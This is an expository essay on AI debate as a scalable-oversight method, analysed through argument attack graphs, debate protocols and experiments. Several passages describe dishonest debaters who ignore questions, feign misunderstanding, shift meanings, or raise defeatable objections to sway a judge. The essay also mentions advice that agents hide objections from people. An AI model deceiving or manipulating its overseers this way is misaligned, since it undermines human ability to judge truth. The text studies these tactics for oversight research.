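The theorem gives a sense of how much instability adds to Bob's work. Each extra round shrinks the minimum reward for an honest Alice by a factor of ρ, so Bob's probabilities must be more precise by the same factor. The proven bound on his work grows with the square of that precision, so each round multiplies it by ρ², while the number of steps in the full argument grows by a factor of q. In the long run, by this bound, debate takes less work than checking every step only if ρ² is less than q. An argument that needs all its subclaims never meets this condition.

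The drug example meets this condition if each round considers more than 16 studies. But the bound also contains the factor 2³ᵠ, because Bob has to consider every combination of true and false subclaims. For 18 studies, this factor is about 18 quadrillion. These numbers are upper limits on what Bob might need. A trained model could need far less, but it would take experiments to find out how much less.

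## Which AI debate rules keep the attack graph free of cycles

The last-unrefuted-claim rule needs a finite attack tree, and Demski and Shah disagreed about whether lines of argument in an AI debate come to an end. That depends partly on the rules of the debate. We can put these questions to any set of rules:

- Does every move attack only earlier moves?
- Does a restated argument count as a new one?
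- Is a disagreement one-way or mutual?

If every move attacks only earlier moves, the moves can't form a cycle, so by Dung's theorem the four semantics agree.

A semantics evaluates arguments, though, and one argument can appear in several moves. Suppose Alice makes a point, Bob objects, and Alice answers the objection by making the same point again. If we count each move as a separate argument, the three arguments form a chain and Alice wins. If we count Alice's repeated point as one argument, it and Bob's objection attack each other, as in the Nixon graph. The arguments can therefore form a cycle even when the moves don't.

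### Free-text debate

The rules Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 let both agents state an answer and then take turns writing whatever they like. The rules don't specify which statement a new one attacks. A debater can even attack a later move by answering an objection before the opponent raises it. If the opponent raises it anyway and explains why the answer fails, the objection and the answer attack each other.

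In the vacation debate, as we saw, Alaska and Bali may attack each other. The grounded labels after each statement depend on how we draw this conflict:

| Latest statement | Bali attacks Alaska | Alaska and Bali attack each other |
|---|---|---|
| Alaska | Alaska in | Alaska in |
| Bali | Bali in, Alaska out | both undecided |
| The passport won't arrive in time | Bali out, Alaska in | Bali out, Alaska in |
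| Expedited service takes two weeks | Bali in, Alaska out | both undecided |

After the fourth statement, Bob wins if the attack is one-way, and nobody wins if it is mutual.

Irving and colleagues assume that the judge can compare any two destinations and prefers Bali to Alaska because it sounds warmer, so Bali attacks Alaska but Alaska does not attack Bali. If the judge's preferences form a consistent ranking, every attack goes from a better destination to a worse one, and no cycle can arise. Alice then wins only if she opens with the best destination. But a judge might prefer Bali to Alaska for the weather, Alaska to Hawaii for the scenery, and Hawaii to Bali for the shorter flight. These preferences create a cycle of attacks, and whoever answers second can always name a destination that the judge prefers to the first.

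Free text also lets debaters repeat themselves. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates they ran at OpenAI in 2019. One debater defended the correct answer and the other a worse one, taking turns to make statements of up to 350 characters. They often repeated slightly different versions of their most compelling point instead of narrowing the disagreement. The dishonest debater could ignore questions or pretend not to understand them, and judges struggled to keep track of which objections had been answered. Even very smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate did not reliably pick the right side.

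Irving and colleagues also consider having both agents speak at the same time, so that neither gains by going first or second. Each statement then responds only to earlier rounds, but two statements from the same round can contradict each other. Because neither came first, this allows mutual attacks even if every statement counts as a new argument.

### Drawing a tree does not end a circular dispute

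Earlier, we turned an acyclic graph into a tree with the same root label by copying shared arguments. If we do this with the mutual attack between Alaska and Bali, the copying never ends. Alaska is the root, and Bali attacks it. The passport objection and a copy of Alaska both attack Bali. The reply about expedited service attacks the passport objection, and a copy of Bali attacks the copy of Alaska. That copy of Bali has copies of the same two attackers, and so on.

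A debate has to stop somewhere, so suppose we cut the tree after a fixed number of replies:

| Replies allowed | Lowest arguments in the tree | Label of Alaska at the root |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Alaska | in |
| 1 | Bali | out |
| 2 | Alaska, passport objection | in |
| 3 | Bali, expedited service | out |
| 4 | Alaska, passport objection | in |
| 5 | Bali, expedited service | out |

In an endless line of replies, the label flips with every extra reply and never settles. On the bridge tree it also flipped at first, but it stayed "out" from the third reply on because the debaters had no more arguments. In both cases, the four semantics agree on every cut tree, but the verdict depends on where we cut.

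A judge who runs the debate with two limits, as the previous section suggested, will see that Alaska wins whenever its defender speaks last and loses whenever its critic does, so no pair of limits settles the question. The judge still can't tell whether the dispute is circular or just needs more replies, because a long finite tree can give the same results when the limits are small.

### Settling a tie by rule

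A debate that has to name a winner needs a tie-breaking rule, and whoever writes that rule decides a question on which the semantics disagree.

One rule that keeps the attack graph free of cycles is that a reply attacks the statement it answers, never the reverse. If two debaters propose different destinations, the one proposed second then defeats the first, whichever it is.

Another rule bars both debaters from using an argument that has already come up. If Alice opens with Alaska and Bob answers with Bali, she can't repeat Alaska. She has to raise the passport, Bob mentions expedited service, and she loses. If Bob opens with Bali and Alice answers with Alaska, he can't repeat Bali, so he loses at once. Whoever opens loses, which matches grounded semantics, since it accepts neither destination. If only the critic has to avoid repetition, as in Caminada's game for preferred semantics, the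 opener wins with either destination. So the rule about who may repeat an argument determines which semantics the debate follows.

The burden of proof has the same effect. An undecided label counts as a loss for the debater who proposes a destination if that debater has to establish it, and as a win if the critic has to refute it. With the same arguments, Alaska therefore fails if Alice carries the burden and stands if Bob does.

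Running a debate twice can expose such a tie. Irving and colleagues suggest holding two debates on each question, with each agent opening one, and then judging once which agent did better overall. If the arguments are evenly matched and the rules favour the second speaker, each agent wins one debate.

### The OpenAI rules of 2019

When free text failed, Barnes and colleagues wrote stricter rules. A round concerns one claim, which one debater defends and the other objects to:

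1. Both debaters write an argument of two to four claims at the same time, in at most 250 characters.
2. Both then object, again at the same time, to claims in the other's argument or to the way the claims fit together.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges each objection against them. A conceded objection becomes part of their argument.
4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round, and the number of rounds left falls by one.
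5. When no challenged objection remains or the limit runs out, the judge decides the current round, and this decides the whole debate.

In one example, the dishonest debater claims there are 9 primes up to 20, and the honest one objects that there are 8. In the next round they dispute whether there are 5 or 4 primes up to 10, and in the last, whether there are 2 or 1 between 5 and 10.

The objections in step 2 attack only claims that the debaters have already written. But the debaters write their step 1 arguments at the same time and for opposite conclusions, and their objections can contradict each other too. For example, one debater can object that there are 4 primes up to 10, not 5, and the other that there are 5, not 4. A graph of the whole round would therefore contain a mutual attack. The rules avoid this by having the debaters pursue only one objection and drop the rest. To be safe,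 Barnes and colleagues let the dishonest debater choose which one.

The final decision is also one-way. The judge decides whether the claim together with the objection is more accurate and helpful than the claim alone. The rules treat an argument as correct unless the opponent can show a flaw in it, which lets a debater rely on a flawed argument if nobody can find the flaw.

If the debaters concede every objection, the judge has to assume that each one would probably have succeeded, but Barnes and colleagues doubt this assumption. A dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning gains by raising any objection with more than a 10% chance of succeeding, while the honest debater gains by challenging it only if doing so improves their chances of winning. The honest debater may therefore leave an objection unanswered because answering is risky, even though a good answer exists.

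The rules let a debater return to an earlier claim in a later round. Demski's debater, who defends one false sum with another, could keep doing so until the limit ends the debate, leaving the circular dispute unresolved.

The rules also address arguments that change their meaning. In one physics debate, a debater argued that when the air escapes from a bubble in an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice with its air. The ice alone does displace more water, but that doesn't make the tub overflow. The tub would overflow if the ice and air together displaced more, but they don't. The debater can defend the claim about displacement with the first meaning and the conclusion with the second, so a single argument in the attack graph seems to survive both objections. If we draw one argument for each meaning,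 each has an objection it can't survive.

Cross-examination forces the debater to commit to one meaning. The opponent may question a copy of the debater from the moment of the original statement. The copy has seen nothing that came later, so it can't fit its answer to the current line of attack. Whichever meaning it chooses, one of the objections succeeds. In the debate about primes, "between 5 and 10" is ambiguous in the same way. If the phrase includes 5, the range contains 2 primes, but the debater has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, the range contains only 1.

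When the debater is a language model, removing the later messages and asking again is enough. For human debaters, Barnes and colleagues suggest returning to the earlier round if an answer surprises the questioner. The opponent then commits to an answer, and both continue from there. A debater who is about to lose could send the debate back repeatedly, so this version ends only if both sides act in good faith.

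### Claims that get smaller

The debate about the primes up to 20 does not need its depth limit, because each round concerns fewer numbers than the one before. In the prime-counting debate of Irving and colleagues, the rules guarantee this. Suppose that Alice claims there are 19 primes up to 64, when there are really 18. In each round she splits the range, and Bob picks a half with a wrong count:

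| Range | Alice's count | Lower half | Upper half | Bob's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 19 | 12 | 7 | 1–32 |
| 1–32 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 17–32 |
| 17–32 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 25–32 |
| 25–32 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 25–28 |
| 25–28 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 25–26 |
| 25–26 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 25 |

After six splits, Alice has to claim that 25 is prime, and the judge can see that it is 5 × 5. Until then, the judge only has to check that each pair of counts adds up. Alice could have put her error elsewhere, but she could not avoid making one. Bob never offers a count of his own, so he makes no claim that Alice could attack in return.

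No claim can come up twice in this debate, because each covers half as many numbers as the one before. The same reasoning applies whenever each claim has a whole-number size and every reply is smaller than the claim it attacks. A cycle would have to contain a claim smaller than itself. Replies also can't continue forever, because a whole number can't keep decreasing forever. The attack graph is therefore well-founded even if the debaters can choose from infinitely many statements, and the debate needs no depth limit.

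The order of claims can prevent cycles, just as their size can. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof that is thousands of pages long. Alice says the first mistake is Lemma 23.8, and Bob answers that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem. Since Alice called the lemma the first mistake, she has accepted everything before it and can't now attack the theorem. The debate can only be about whether the lemma follows from it.

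In many disputes, the claims have no size or order. The case for Alaska is not a smaller version of the case for Bali, and in the vaccination debate, the claim that medical organisations have conflicts of interest is not a smaller version of the claim that other sources are unreliable. For questions that involve weighing evidence, Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater state a summary and the other challenge some part of it. They note that this works perfectly when the considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition, as the prime counts do, but may not work in general.

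### Checking one step of a written argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) applies halving to any reasoning process that the debaters can write out step by step, where each step either follows fixed instructions or asks for a human judgment. Alice claims the process ends in yes. She describes its state at the halfway point, Bob says whether the error comes before or after it, and they continue with that half. When one step is left, the judge checks it with at most one human judgment. An honest debater does little more work than it takes to run the process, and wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

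In another of their protocols, Alice writes out the whole process at once, Bob names one step, and the judge checks only that step. We can draw this as an attack tree with three levels, with Alice's record of the process at the root. Bob has one possible objection to each step, and if the step is correct, the judge's finding attacks that objection. The root is in exactly when every step is correct.

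Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Debate is efficient with your time* how many bits the judge must read when the process is a logic circuit. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names a gate whose output he thinks is wrong. With 1,048,576 gates, the judge reads 20 bits to identify that gate and three more for its output and two inputs.

We can use this method to check labels, since the labels of an acyclic graph are the outputs of a circuit of NOR gates. Suppose Alice wants the council to reopen the bridge, so she needs c to be in. Then x and y must be out. But y is out only if q is in, and q is in only if r is out. Nothing attacks r, so it can't be out. Bob points to r, and the judge needs to look at only one label. Alice could mislabel a different argument instead, but some label would still break the rules.

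Checking each label against the rules is no longer enough to settle a debate when the graph has a cycle. In the vacation debate with a mutual attack, Alice can label Alaska in, Bali out, the passport objection out and expedited service in. Every label obeys the rules, so Bob can find no mistake. Bob could also write a labelling with Bali in and Alaska out, and Alice would find no mistake either. If the rules award the win to a debater whose record has no visible mistake, Alice wins whenever some stable extension contains her claim. Similarly, two NOR gates that feed each other form a latch, which stores a bit because it can rest in either of two states. The protocols of Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid the problem because their circuits contain no loops and each step of a written process depends only on earlier ones.

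Human judgments also vary, so in the 2023 paper Alice gives a probability for each step. She and Bob then draw the outcome using random numbers from both, so neither can steer it. Bob may stop the debate at any step, and the judge checks only whether Alice's probability for that step was about right. Suppose Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. She excludes one study and says three quarters of raters would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob stops her there, raters look at that study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters.

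The number of ratings doesn't depend on the length of the review, but it grows with the square of K, which bounds how much the final answer can change when the judgments change slightly. Even when K is 1, the constants in the proof give about 20 million ratings of the one disputed study. Those constants were chosen to simplify the proof, and a practical version might need far fewer ratings. In the worst case, however, K is about as large as the number of steps.

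Brown-Cohen and colleagues say their results cover only reasoning that a person could check by reading all of it. Reasoning whose steps have no set order, such as pieces of evidence that support each other, has to be put in order before the debate can start.

### Claims that rest on several subclaims

In an attack tree, one good objection refutes a claim. Irving and colleagues want debates to work the same way, so that showing a flaw in one of an opponent's several arguments is enough. They recognize that this is difficult when several weak pieces of evidence together make a strong case. They suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated it.

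A claim that needs all its subclaims still fits into an attack tree, with an objection for each subclaim and replies to each objection. But suppose a claim holds if most of 99 studies support it, and Alice says that 66 do. One flawed study does not refute her, but 17 would, because they would leave her with 49. To draw this with ordinary attacks, we would need a separate argument for every set of 17 studies out of the 66, about 2.5 quadrillion in all. The graph would still have no cycles, because the studies don't depend on Alice's claim. But refuting the last claim in a debate about one study no longer settles the root.

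Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give a protocol for claims of this kind. It uses a decomposition tree, in which the answer to each question depends on the answers to q subquestions, and a judge can directly answer the questions at the bottom, d levels down. The debaters agree beforehand how the answers combine, for instance by majority. Each round goes as follows:

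1. Alice breaks the current question into subquestions and answers all of them. If her answers don't combine to the conclusion she is defending, she loses.
2. Bob works out how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in these answers. If the sensitivity is above a fixed limit ρ, she loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob draws one subquestion at random, and the next round is about that one.

After d rounds, the judge answers the question that remains, and Alice wins if her answer matches.

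This measure, fractional block sensitivity, is equivalent to the stability that prover-estimator debate relies on. A sensitive block is a set of answers that would change the conclusion if they were all wrong. Bob gives each answer a weight so that every sensitive block weighs at least 1 and the sum of all the weights is as small as possible. That sum is the sensitivity. In the example, each of the 66 studies gets a weight of 1/17, so the sensitivity is 66/17, or about 3.9. If Alice had claimed only 50 supporting studies, a single error would change the conclusion, so each study would get a weight of 1 and the sensitivity would be 50.

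Bob picks a subquestion at random, with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is wrong, her wrong answers form a sensitive block, so he picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. Over d rounds, he catches her with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. He doesn't need to know which answers are wrong, so he avoids the problem of arguments whose flaw nobody can find.

For ρ = 4 and d = 5, this probability is 1 in 1,024. A single win for Alice is therefore almost no evidence for her claim, but about 3,070 repetitions catch a false claim 95% of the time. The full tree would have 99⁵, or about 9.5 billion, questions at the bottom. If every claim had 20 subclaims and needed all of them, ρ would be 20. The debate would then save no work, because that tree also has 20⁵ questions at the bottom.

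Li and colleagues prove that no protocol that learns about human judgment only by asking for it can do much better. If every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the questions at the bottom are all different, a judge needs at least 0.8 × ρᵈ human answers to be right 90% of the time, which is 820 in the example. Doubly-efficient debate would need only one human answer, but the debaters would first have to work through all 9.5 billion questions.

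Bob makes no claims of his own in this protocol, so the attacks are one-way and Alice has the whole burden of proof. A single wrong answer can lose her the debate even if her conclusion is right. The debate ends because the rounds count down from d to 0, but the questions don't have to get smaller. Alice could say that one question rests on a second and that the second rests on the first, and both steps would have a sensitivity of 1. After d rounds, the judge would be left with one of these two hard questions, while the proof assumes that the judge can answer the final question. The agreed rule for combining answers may reject a breakdown, but it is applied to one step at a time, so it would not rule out a loop of two. To keep such loops out, it would have to accept only subquestions that are smaller than the question they answer, as in the prime-counting debate.

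## Cycles in argument graphs drawn from real and machine-written debates

A protocol's rules can keep cycles out of an attack graph. Without such rules, somebody has to read the arguments and decide which attack which. Several websites and research groups have done this for real and machine-written debates, and whether their graphs contain cycles depends largely on how they drew the attacks.

### Formats that allow only trees

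Kialo and Argüman are websites for public debate. Kialo users add each pro or con under an existing claim. Argüman, which developers in Turkey started in 2014 and which was offline by 2023, linked each entry to the one above it with "because", "but" or "however". Every entry has one parent, so the result is always a tree. A user who thinks that Alaska and Bali attack each other would have to post Alaska under Bali and Bali under Alaska as separate entries, so the graph would not show the cycle in the dispute.

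Language models can also turn recorded debates into trees. In *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, Han, Xiong and Ma (2026) did this for 2,186 yes-or-no questions about who won a debate or what a discussion decided. The debates come from six datasets, including online debates, Supreme Court cases and Wikipedia discussions about deleting articles. A model writes one argument on behalf of each speaker, for or against the proposed outcome. At the next level, it writes one supporting and one attacking argument per speaker, each aimed at an argument from the level above. With four speakers and two levels, the tree has 13 nodes, including the outcome.

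These trees don't record which speakers answered which, so they can't show whether the original debate contained cycles. The fixed depth can also affect the result. In a debate about performance-enhancing drugs in sport, the model wrote rebuttals to two speakers who opposed the drugs. The rebuttals raised the score for "the side in favour wins" from 0.49 to 0.53, just above the 0.5 needed for a yes. Yes was the correct answer, but the tree stopped at that level, which left no room for replies to the rebuttals.

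Most links between arguments in a real debate may not be attacks. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) works through a debate about sobriety tests from DebatePedia, a collection of online debates. The example's seven arguments and six links form a tree, but only two of the links are attacks. The other four are supports, which attack graphs leave out.

### Replies in sequence

Replies in a conversation usually attack something already said, which rules out cycles unless a speaker repeats an argument.

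Cheng, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ArgRE*, built a system that shows what happens when attacks do not have to follow the order of the conversation. Its language-model agents negotiate the requirements for a piece of software, each on behalf of a different goal. For a self-driving car, a safety agent might propose taking 500 milliseconds to verify the sensor data, while an efficiency agent wants everything done in 30. Three fixed rules draw the attacks:

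- A critique attacks the proposal it criticises.
- A refined proposal attacks the original proposal.
- A refined proposal also attacks the critique that prompted it.

If the safety agent answers the critique by proposing a shorter check, the new proposal is in, and the critique and the old proposal are out. In all three attacks, a later statement attacks an earlier one.

Cheng and colleagues ran the system 30 times on five case studies and measured cycles with their Graph Cyclicity Index. When agents negotiated in pairs, the index was 0, and grounded and preferred semantics agreed. They then let a language model add attacks between arguments from different pairs, keeping those that passed a threshold. The index rose to about 0.25, and the two semantics diverged. Thresholds that let through more attacks led to more cycles and, in turn, more disagreement between the semantics.

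Published counts of cycles, or of arguments left undecided, are hard to find for debates between people. Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues used argumentation semantics to evaluate VivesDebate, a set of 29 debates from a Catalan tournament. According to *Debatrix* (2024), their method relied heavily on people annotating the speeches. All 29 debates were about the same motion, so a count of their cycles would be weak evidence about debates on other subjects.

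### Proposals made at the same time

When several people or models answer a question independently, no answer comes first, and two answers can easily attack each other. *Rashomon Memory* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) describes a system in which this happens. Three instances of a language model read the same eight events from a company's dealings with a client. One is responsible for the relationship, one for risk and one for finance, and each keeps its own record of the events. When a user asks a question, each instance proposes an answer and can then attack the other proposals. The system then computes the grounded extension.

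Sadowski and Chudziak asked four questions, including some about a 15% discount that the company had given the client:

| Question | Attacks | Proposals accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Was the discount a good decision? | 0 | all three |
| Should we extend similar terms to the client's subsidiary? | 2 | risk, finance |
| What is our risk exposure from this client? | 3 | risk |
| How should we prepare for the quarterly review? | 6 | none |

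The first three graphs have no cycles. For the question about risk exposure, the risk instance attacked both of the others, the finance instance attacked the relationship instance, and no instance attacked back.

On the last question, one instance argued for repairing the partnership, one for dealing with compliance problems and one for recovering the profit margin, and each attacked the other two. All three proposals are undecided, and there are three preferred extensions with one proposal each, as with the three rival destinations. The system then shows the user all three answers and explains that the choice depends on the team's priorities, which a debate that has to name a winner can't do.

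Three of the twelve proposals were therefore undecided, all on the same question. But this is a demonstration with one client and four questions, and Sadowski and Chudziak make no claim about how well the system works. They also told the models to attack only for a genuine reason related to the question, which probably reduced the number of attacks.

### StructDebate

Misra, Orvieto and colleagues (2026), in *GRASP*, created a much larger set of machine-written arguments called StructDebate. They took 50 motions from a public collection, such as whether to ban facial recognition in public spaces, and had five language models write arguments in two ways:

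- In the pooled setting, the models wrote arguments for and against each motion independently. This gave 50 sets of 40 arguments.
- In the multi-turn setting, a model debated itself for ten turns and could see what it had already written. This gave 250 debates of 20 arguments.

The multi-turn debates are only partly sequences of replies, because the instructions required only the side against the motion to address the previous turns.

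Six other models then identified the attacks by reading two arguments at a time and scoring, from 0 to 1, how strongly one attacks the other. Each model scored every pair in both directions, which makes 380 scores for 20 arguments. The models had no information about when each argument was made, so an argument from the second turn could attack one from the eighth.

Misra and colleagues don't report the number of cycles, but the share of scores they report as above zero is high enough that there must be some. Without cycles, two arguments can't attack each other, so at most 190 of the 380 scores could be above zero. In four multi-turn debates scored by the same model, the share was between 57% and 65%. Even 57% is about 217 attacks, so at least 27 of the 190 pairs attack each other. In a debate about breaking up technology monopolies, 95% to 98% of some models' scores were above zero, so at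 least 171 pairs attack each other.

Many of these attacks are weak, with positive scores averaging only 0.26 to 0.37 in the same four debates. In a pooled debate about arts funding, one argument had 29 attackers. If the 40 arguments were split evenly between the two sides, at least nine of those attackers were on its own side. Misra and colleagues also drew graphs with only the attacks that scored above 0.6, and say that these differ in how many attacks run both ways. In the debate about monopolies, other models gave a positive score in only about 50% to 65% of cases for the same 20 arguments. The number of cycles therefore depends on both the cut-off and the model.

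Grounded semantics would probably accept little in the full graphs. In a debate about police searches, even the argument ranked first in the final ranking had ten attackers. If every argument has an attacker, the grounded extension is empty.

Misra and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating a strength for each argument instead of a label:

strength of a = (1 + β × defence of a) / (1 + α × attack on a)

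The attack on a is the sum of its attackers' strengths, each multiplied by the score of its attack. The defence is a similar sum over the arguments that attack those attackers. The numbers α and β control how much attack and defence matter.

In a graph with cycles, we can't calculate strengths in order of height, so the program starts every argument at a strength of 1 and applies the formula repeatedly until the numbers settle. Misra and colleagues prove that they settle on a single result if α and β are small enough. The limit for α is 1 divided by four times the largest total of attack scores against any argument. In the monopoly debate, one argument had 12 attackers with an average score of 0.64, a total of 7.68, so α could be at most about 0.03. The experiments use α = 1, so the proof does not cover them, although Misra and colleagues note that the limit is for the worst case.

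The method made the models agree more. The average correlation between the six models' rankings was about 0.3 (1 means identical rankings) when they ranked the arguments directly, and about 0.6 when the program ranked the arguments from each model's attack scores. But two models can agree on a ranking without agreeing on which side should win. Misra and colleagues also stress that strength does not measure whether an argument is true or persuasive.

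They also tested the attack scores on twelve pages from iDebate, a website where editors pair each point with a counterpoint. The pages contain 152 such pairs. The editors' counterpoints averaged 0.76 as attacks on their points, while other arguments on the same page averaged 0.38. For two-thirds of the points, the paired counterpoint was among the five strongest attackers.

The editors and the models therefore produce very different graphs from the same text. The editors' graph consists of 152 separate attacks and has no cycles. Nobody answers the counterpoints, so every counterpoint is in and every point is out, whether it is for or against the motion. The models found many more attacks, some of which are probably real, since a point for a motion often conflicts with several points against it.

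### Giving a contradiction a direction

If two sources contradict each other, each is a reason to doubt the other, which creates a cycle. Han and colleagues remove these cycles in a second method, which checks claims against passages from the web. A model marks which passages contradict each other and scores how credible each one is. The more credible passage attacks the less credible one, and if the scores are equal, neither attacks the other. Every attack therefore goes from a higher-scored passage to a lower-scored one, so the attacks cannot form a cycle.

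With ten passages per question, the grounded extension contained every passage for 73% of the questions in one dataset, 82% in another and 94% in a third. Extensions are conflict-free, so the graphs for these questions had no attacks. The graphs for the remaining 27%, 18% and 6% had at least one. If Han and colleagues had drawn each contradiction as a mutual attack, at least these shares of the graphs would have contained cycles, and grounded semantics would have left every passage involved in a contradiction undecided.

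One question is whether a very spicy pepper burned a hole through a man's esophagus. It did not; retching and vomiting caused the tear. One of the five passages is a news headline that describes a burn, and another, from the body of the same report, gives vomiting as the cause. The model scored the body 0.62 and the headline 0.40, so the body attacks the headline. The full graph has six attacks, and grounded semantics accepts three passages, including the body.

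With mutual attacks, it would accept none of the five passages, because each is involved in at least one contradiction. Five passages make ten pairs, and the three accepted passages don't attack each other, so the six attacks fall among the other seven pairs. Each passage belongs to at least two of those seven, so six attacks can't all avoid it. The credibility scores therefore determined which passages were accepted, and the absence of cycles is no evidence that the sources agreed.

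### Do real disputes fit an argument map?

In *Your Attempt To Solve Debate Will Not Work*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that projects to map arguments are doomed, whatever shape the map has. His example is the claim that Covid lockdowns hurt the economy. Even if that is true, it does not follow that lockdowns were bad. To conclude that, we would need to know how large the harm was, weigh it against the benefits of a particular lockdown, and have a theory of what makes an outcome good. Someone who opposes lockdowns on civil rights grounds could still call the whole comparison irrelevant. Alexander thinks adding more claims to the map does not help, because the conclusion should be a probability rather than something that follows by logic.

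Attack graphs avoid part of this objection because they don't break an argument into premises. "Lockdowns are bad because they hurt the economy" is one node, and "the lives they save matter more" attacks it. The argument from civil rights is another node with the same conclusion, and it can be labelled in when the economic argument is labelled out. But somebody has to weigh the lives against the economy before drawing the attack, and the graph records only the result. People who weigh them differently will draw different graphs.

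Numbers are of limited help. Misra and colleagues' strengths are not probabilities. Han and colleagues calculate a score for a debate's outcome, but the calculation starts from a model's overall impression of the debate. Without that impression, their method's accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.7%, about the same as that of a model that simply read the debate.

Alexander also argues that disagreements rarely come down to a false fact or a logical fallacy. He once took part in a panel on why people disagree about the risks of AI. The closest the panel came to an answer was that some people put a lot of weight on a theoretical argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress becomes extremely fast, while others distrust theoretical arguments and expect slow change. Neither side was making an obvious mistake.

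This disagreement can be drawn as an attack graph in which two arguments attack each other, like those about Nixon. The graph doesn't settle the dispute, but it shows that a verdict would depend on a tie-breaking rule. If Alexander is right that most disputes are about how to weigh the evidence, then mutual attacks should be common in them, though he bases this on his experience with about a dozen failed projects rather than a count of disputes.

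Some of his other objections don't apply to AI debate. He doubts that enough people want to argue carefully online to sustain a mapping website, but a developer can train models to argue under whatever rules it chooses. He also points out that no new format for arguing has really caught on in two thousand years. That is a reason to expect little from another website for people, but it is weaker evidence about debates between models, which can split a question into thousands of steps without getting bored.

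## Experiments on how people and language models judge argument trees

The four semantics give the same labels on a finite attack tree, so a judge who follows any of them reaches the same verdict. But most judges just read the arguments and form an opinion. Psychologists and computer scientists have tested how closely these opinions match the labels, first with people and more recently with language models.

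### Do people trust a claim again once its attacker is refuted?

Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*, used chains of three arguments, such as:

- A: The battery of Alex's car isn't working, so the car will halt.
- B: Someone changed the battery today, so it is working.
- C: The garage was closed today, so nobody changed the battery.

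If B attacks A and C attacks B, then A and C are in and B is out. The researchers approached 20 people in offices, shopping malls and open spaces in Dubai and gave each of them six such chains. People rated the conclusion of A from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true) after seeing A alone, then A with B, then all three arguments. The average rating was 5.9 for A alone, 4.0 after B and 5.2 after C, so people regained about 63% of the confidence they had lost.

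The fall to 4.0 fits the labels. People rated the conclusion, not the argument, and a car with a working battery may still halt for another reason, so a rating of 4, the middle of the scale, is sensible for a conclusion that has lost its only support. But A is labelled "in" both when it stands alone and when C defends it, so the labels don't explain the gap between 5.9 and 5.2. Rahwan and colleagues found a similar gap in a second study with 47 people.

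They suggest that people in an experiment hold back their own doubts about the arguments. Once the experimenter raises one objection, people start to think of others. Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen, in *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*, tested this explanation online with three groups:

- 103 people saw the arguments one at a time, as in Dubai. Their average was 5.61 for A alone and 5.21 after C.
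- 96 people saw all three arguments at once, so no objection could come as a surprise. Their average was 5.12, which is not significantly different from 5.21.
- 110 people first read the general rules behind the arguments, for instance that a battery works if someone changed it the same day. This should have made them doubt A from the start. Instead, they rated it higher than the first group did, both alone and after C, and their rating still fell between the two.

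The gap therefore appeared again in a larger sample, but the proposed explanation did not hold up.

Another explanation is that people saw a different graph. Cramer and Guillaume (2018), in *Empirical Cognitive Study on Abstract Argumentation Semantics*, showed the Dubai arguments to 27 students and 14 argumentation researchers. Only 17% of the students and 44% of the researchers read the attacks as one-way. Most thought that the arguments attacked each other, which is reasonable, since A relies on the battery being dead and B concludes that it works. If all the attacks are mutual, the graph has cycles. Grounded semantics then accepts nothing, and the preferred extensions are {A, C} and {B}. Someone who reads the arguments this way has good reason to stay unsure about A. The experiment may therefore show how people treat cycles rather than trees.

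If the effect also occurs on trees, AI debaters have an incentive to raise objections they expect their opponents to defeat, because those objections could still lower the judge's confidence in a true claim. Rahwan and colleagues advise software agents that argue with people to avoid bringing up an objection, even when they have a good answer to it. An honest debater who followed this advice would hide points that the judge ought to hear.

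### Which labels people choose

In their main experiment, Cramer and Guillaume used arguments that the students and researchers had mostly read as intended. Of the 130 University of Luxembourg students they tested, 45 received a chain of three arguments and the others received graphs with cycles. In one chain, a 1972 encyclopaedia says that amylase is an enzyme, a 2006 article says that it isn't, and a 2011 study corrects mistakes in the 2006 article. Students first decided on their own whether to accept each argument, reject it or leave it undecided. They then discussed their answers in small groups and gave a final answer.

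The chain had three versions, about science, news reports and a calculation tool, each given to 15 students. In each version, more than half of the students chose the predicted label for every argument, with one exception. This was the first argument in the news version, which claimed that Donald Trump had shot a lion. Its attacker was out, so the claim was in, but only six students (40%) accepted it, while six rejected it and three were undecided. Cramer and Guillaume suggest that some students found the claim too implausible, or trusted news reports less than scientific papers. These students may have had a good objection that was missing from the graph.

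To exclude such outside knowledge, Cramer and Guillaume (2019), in *Technical report of "Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks"*, invented an island with buried treasure. Each islander says where to dig, and some add that another islander can't be trusted, which is a clear one-way attack. The researchers gave 61 students written arguments and diagrams of the attacks, covering 12 graphs with 60 arguments in all.

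Grounded semantics predicted 75.0% of the students' final answers and CF2 75.5%, while the other four semantics tested predicted between 62.8% and 68.4%. We can learn little about trees from these figures, because grounded semantics leaves 48 of the 60 arguments undecided, so at least eight of the 12 graphs must contain a cycle. A student who always answered "undecided" would match grounded semantics on 80% of the arguments, more than the students did. Grounded semantics leaves no argument in a finite tree undecided, so that student would match it on none of them.

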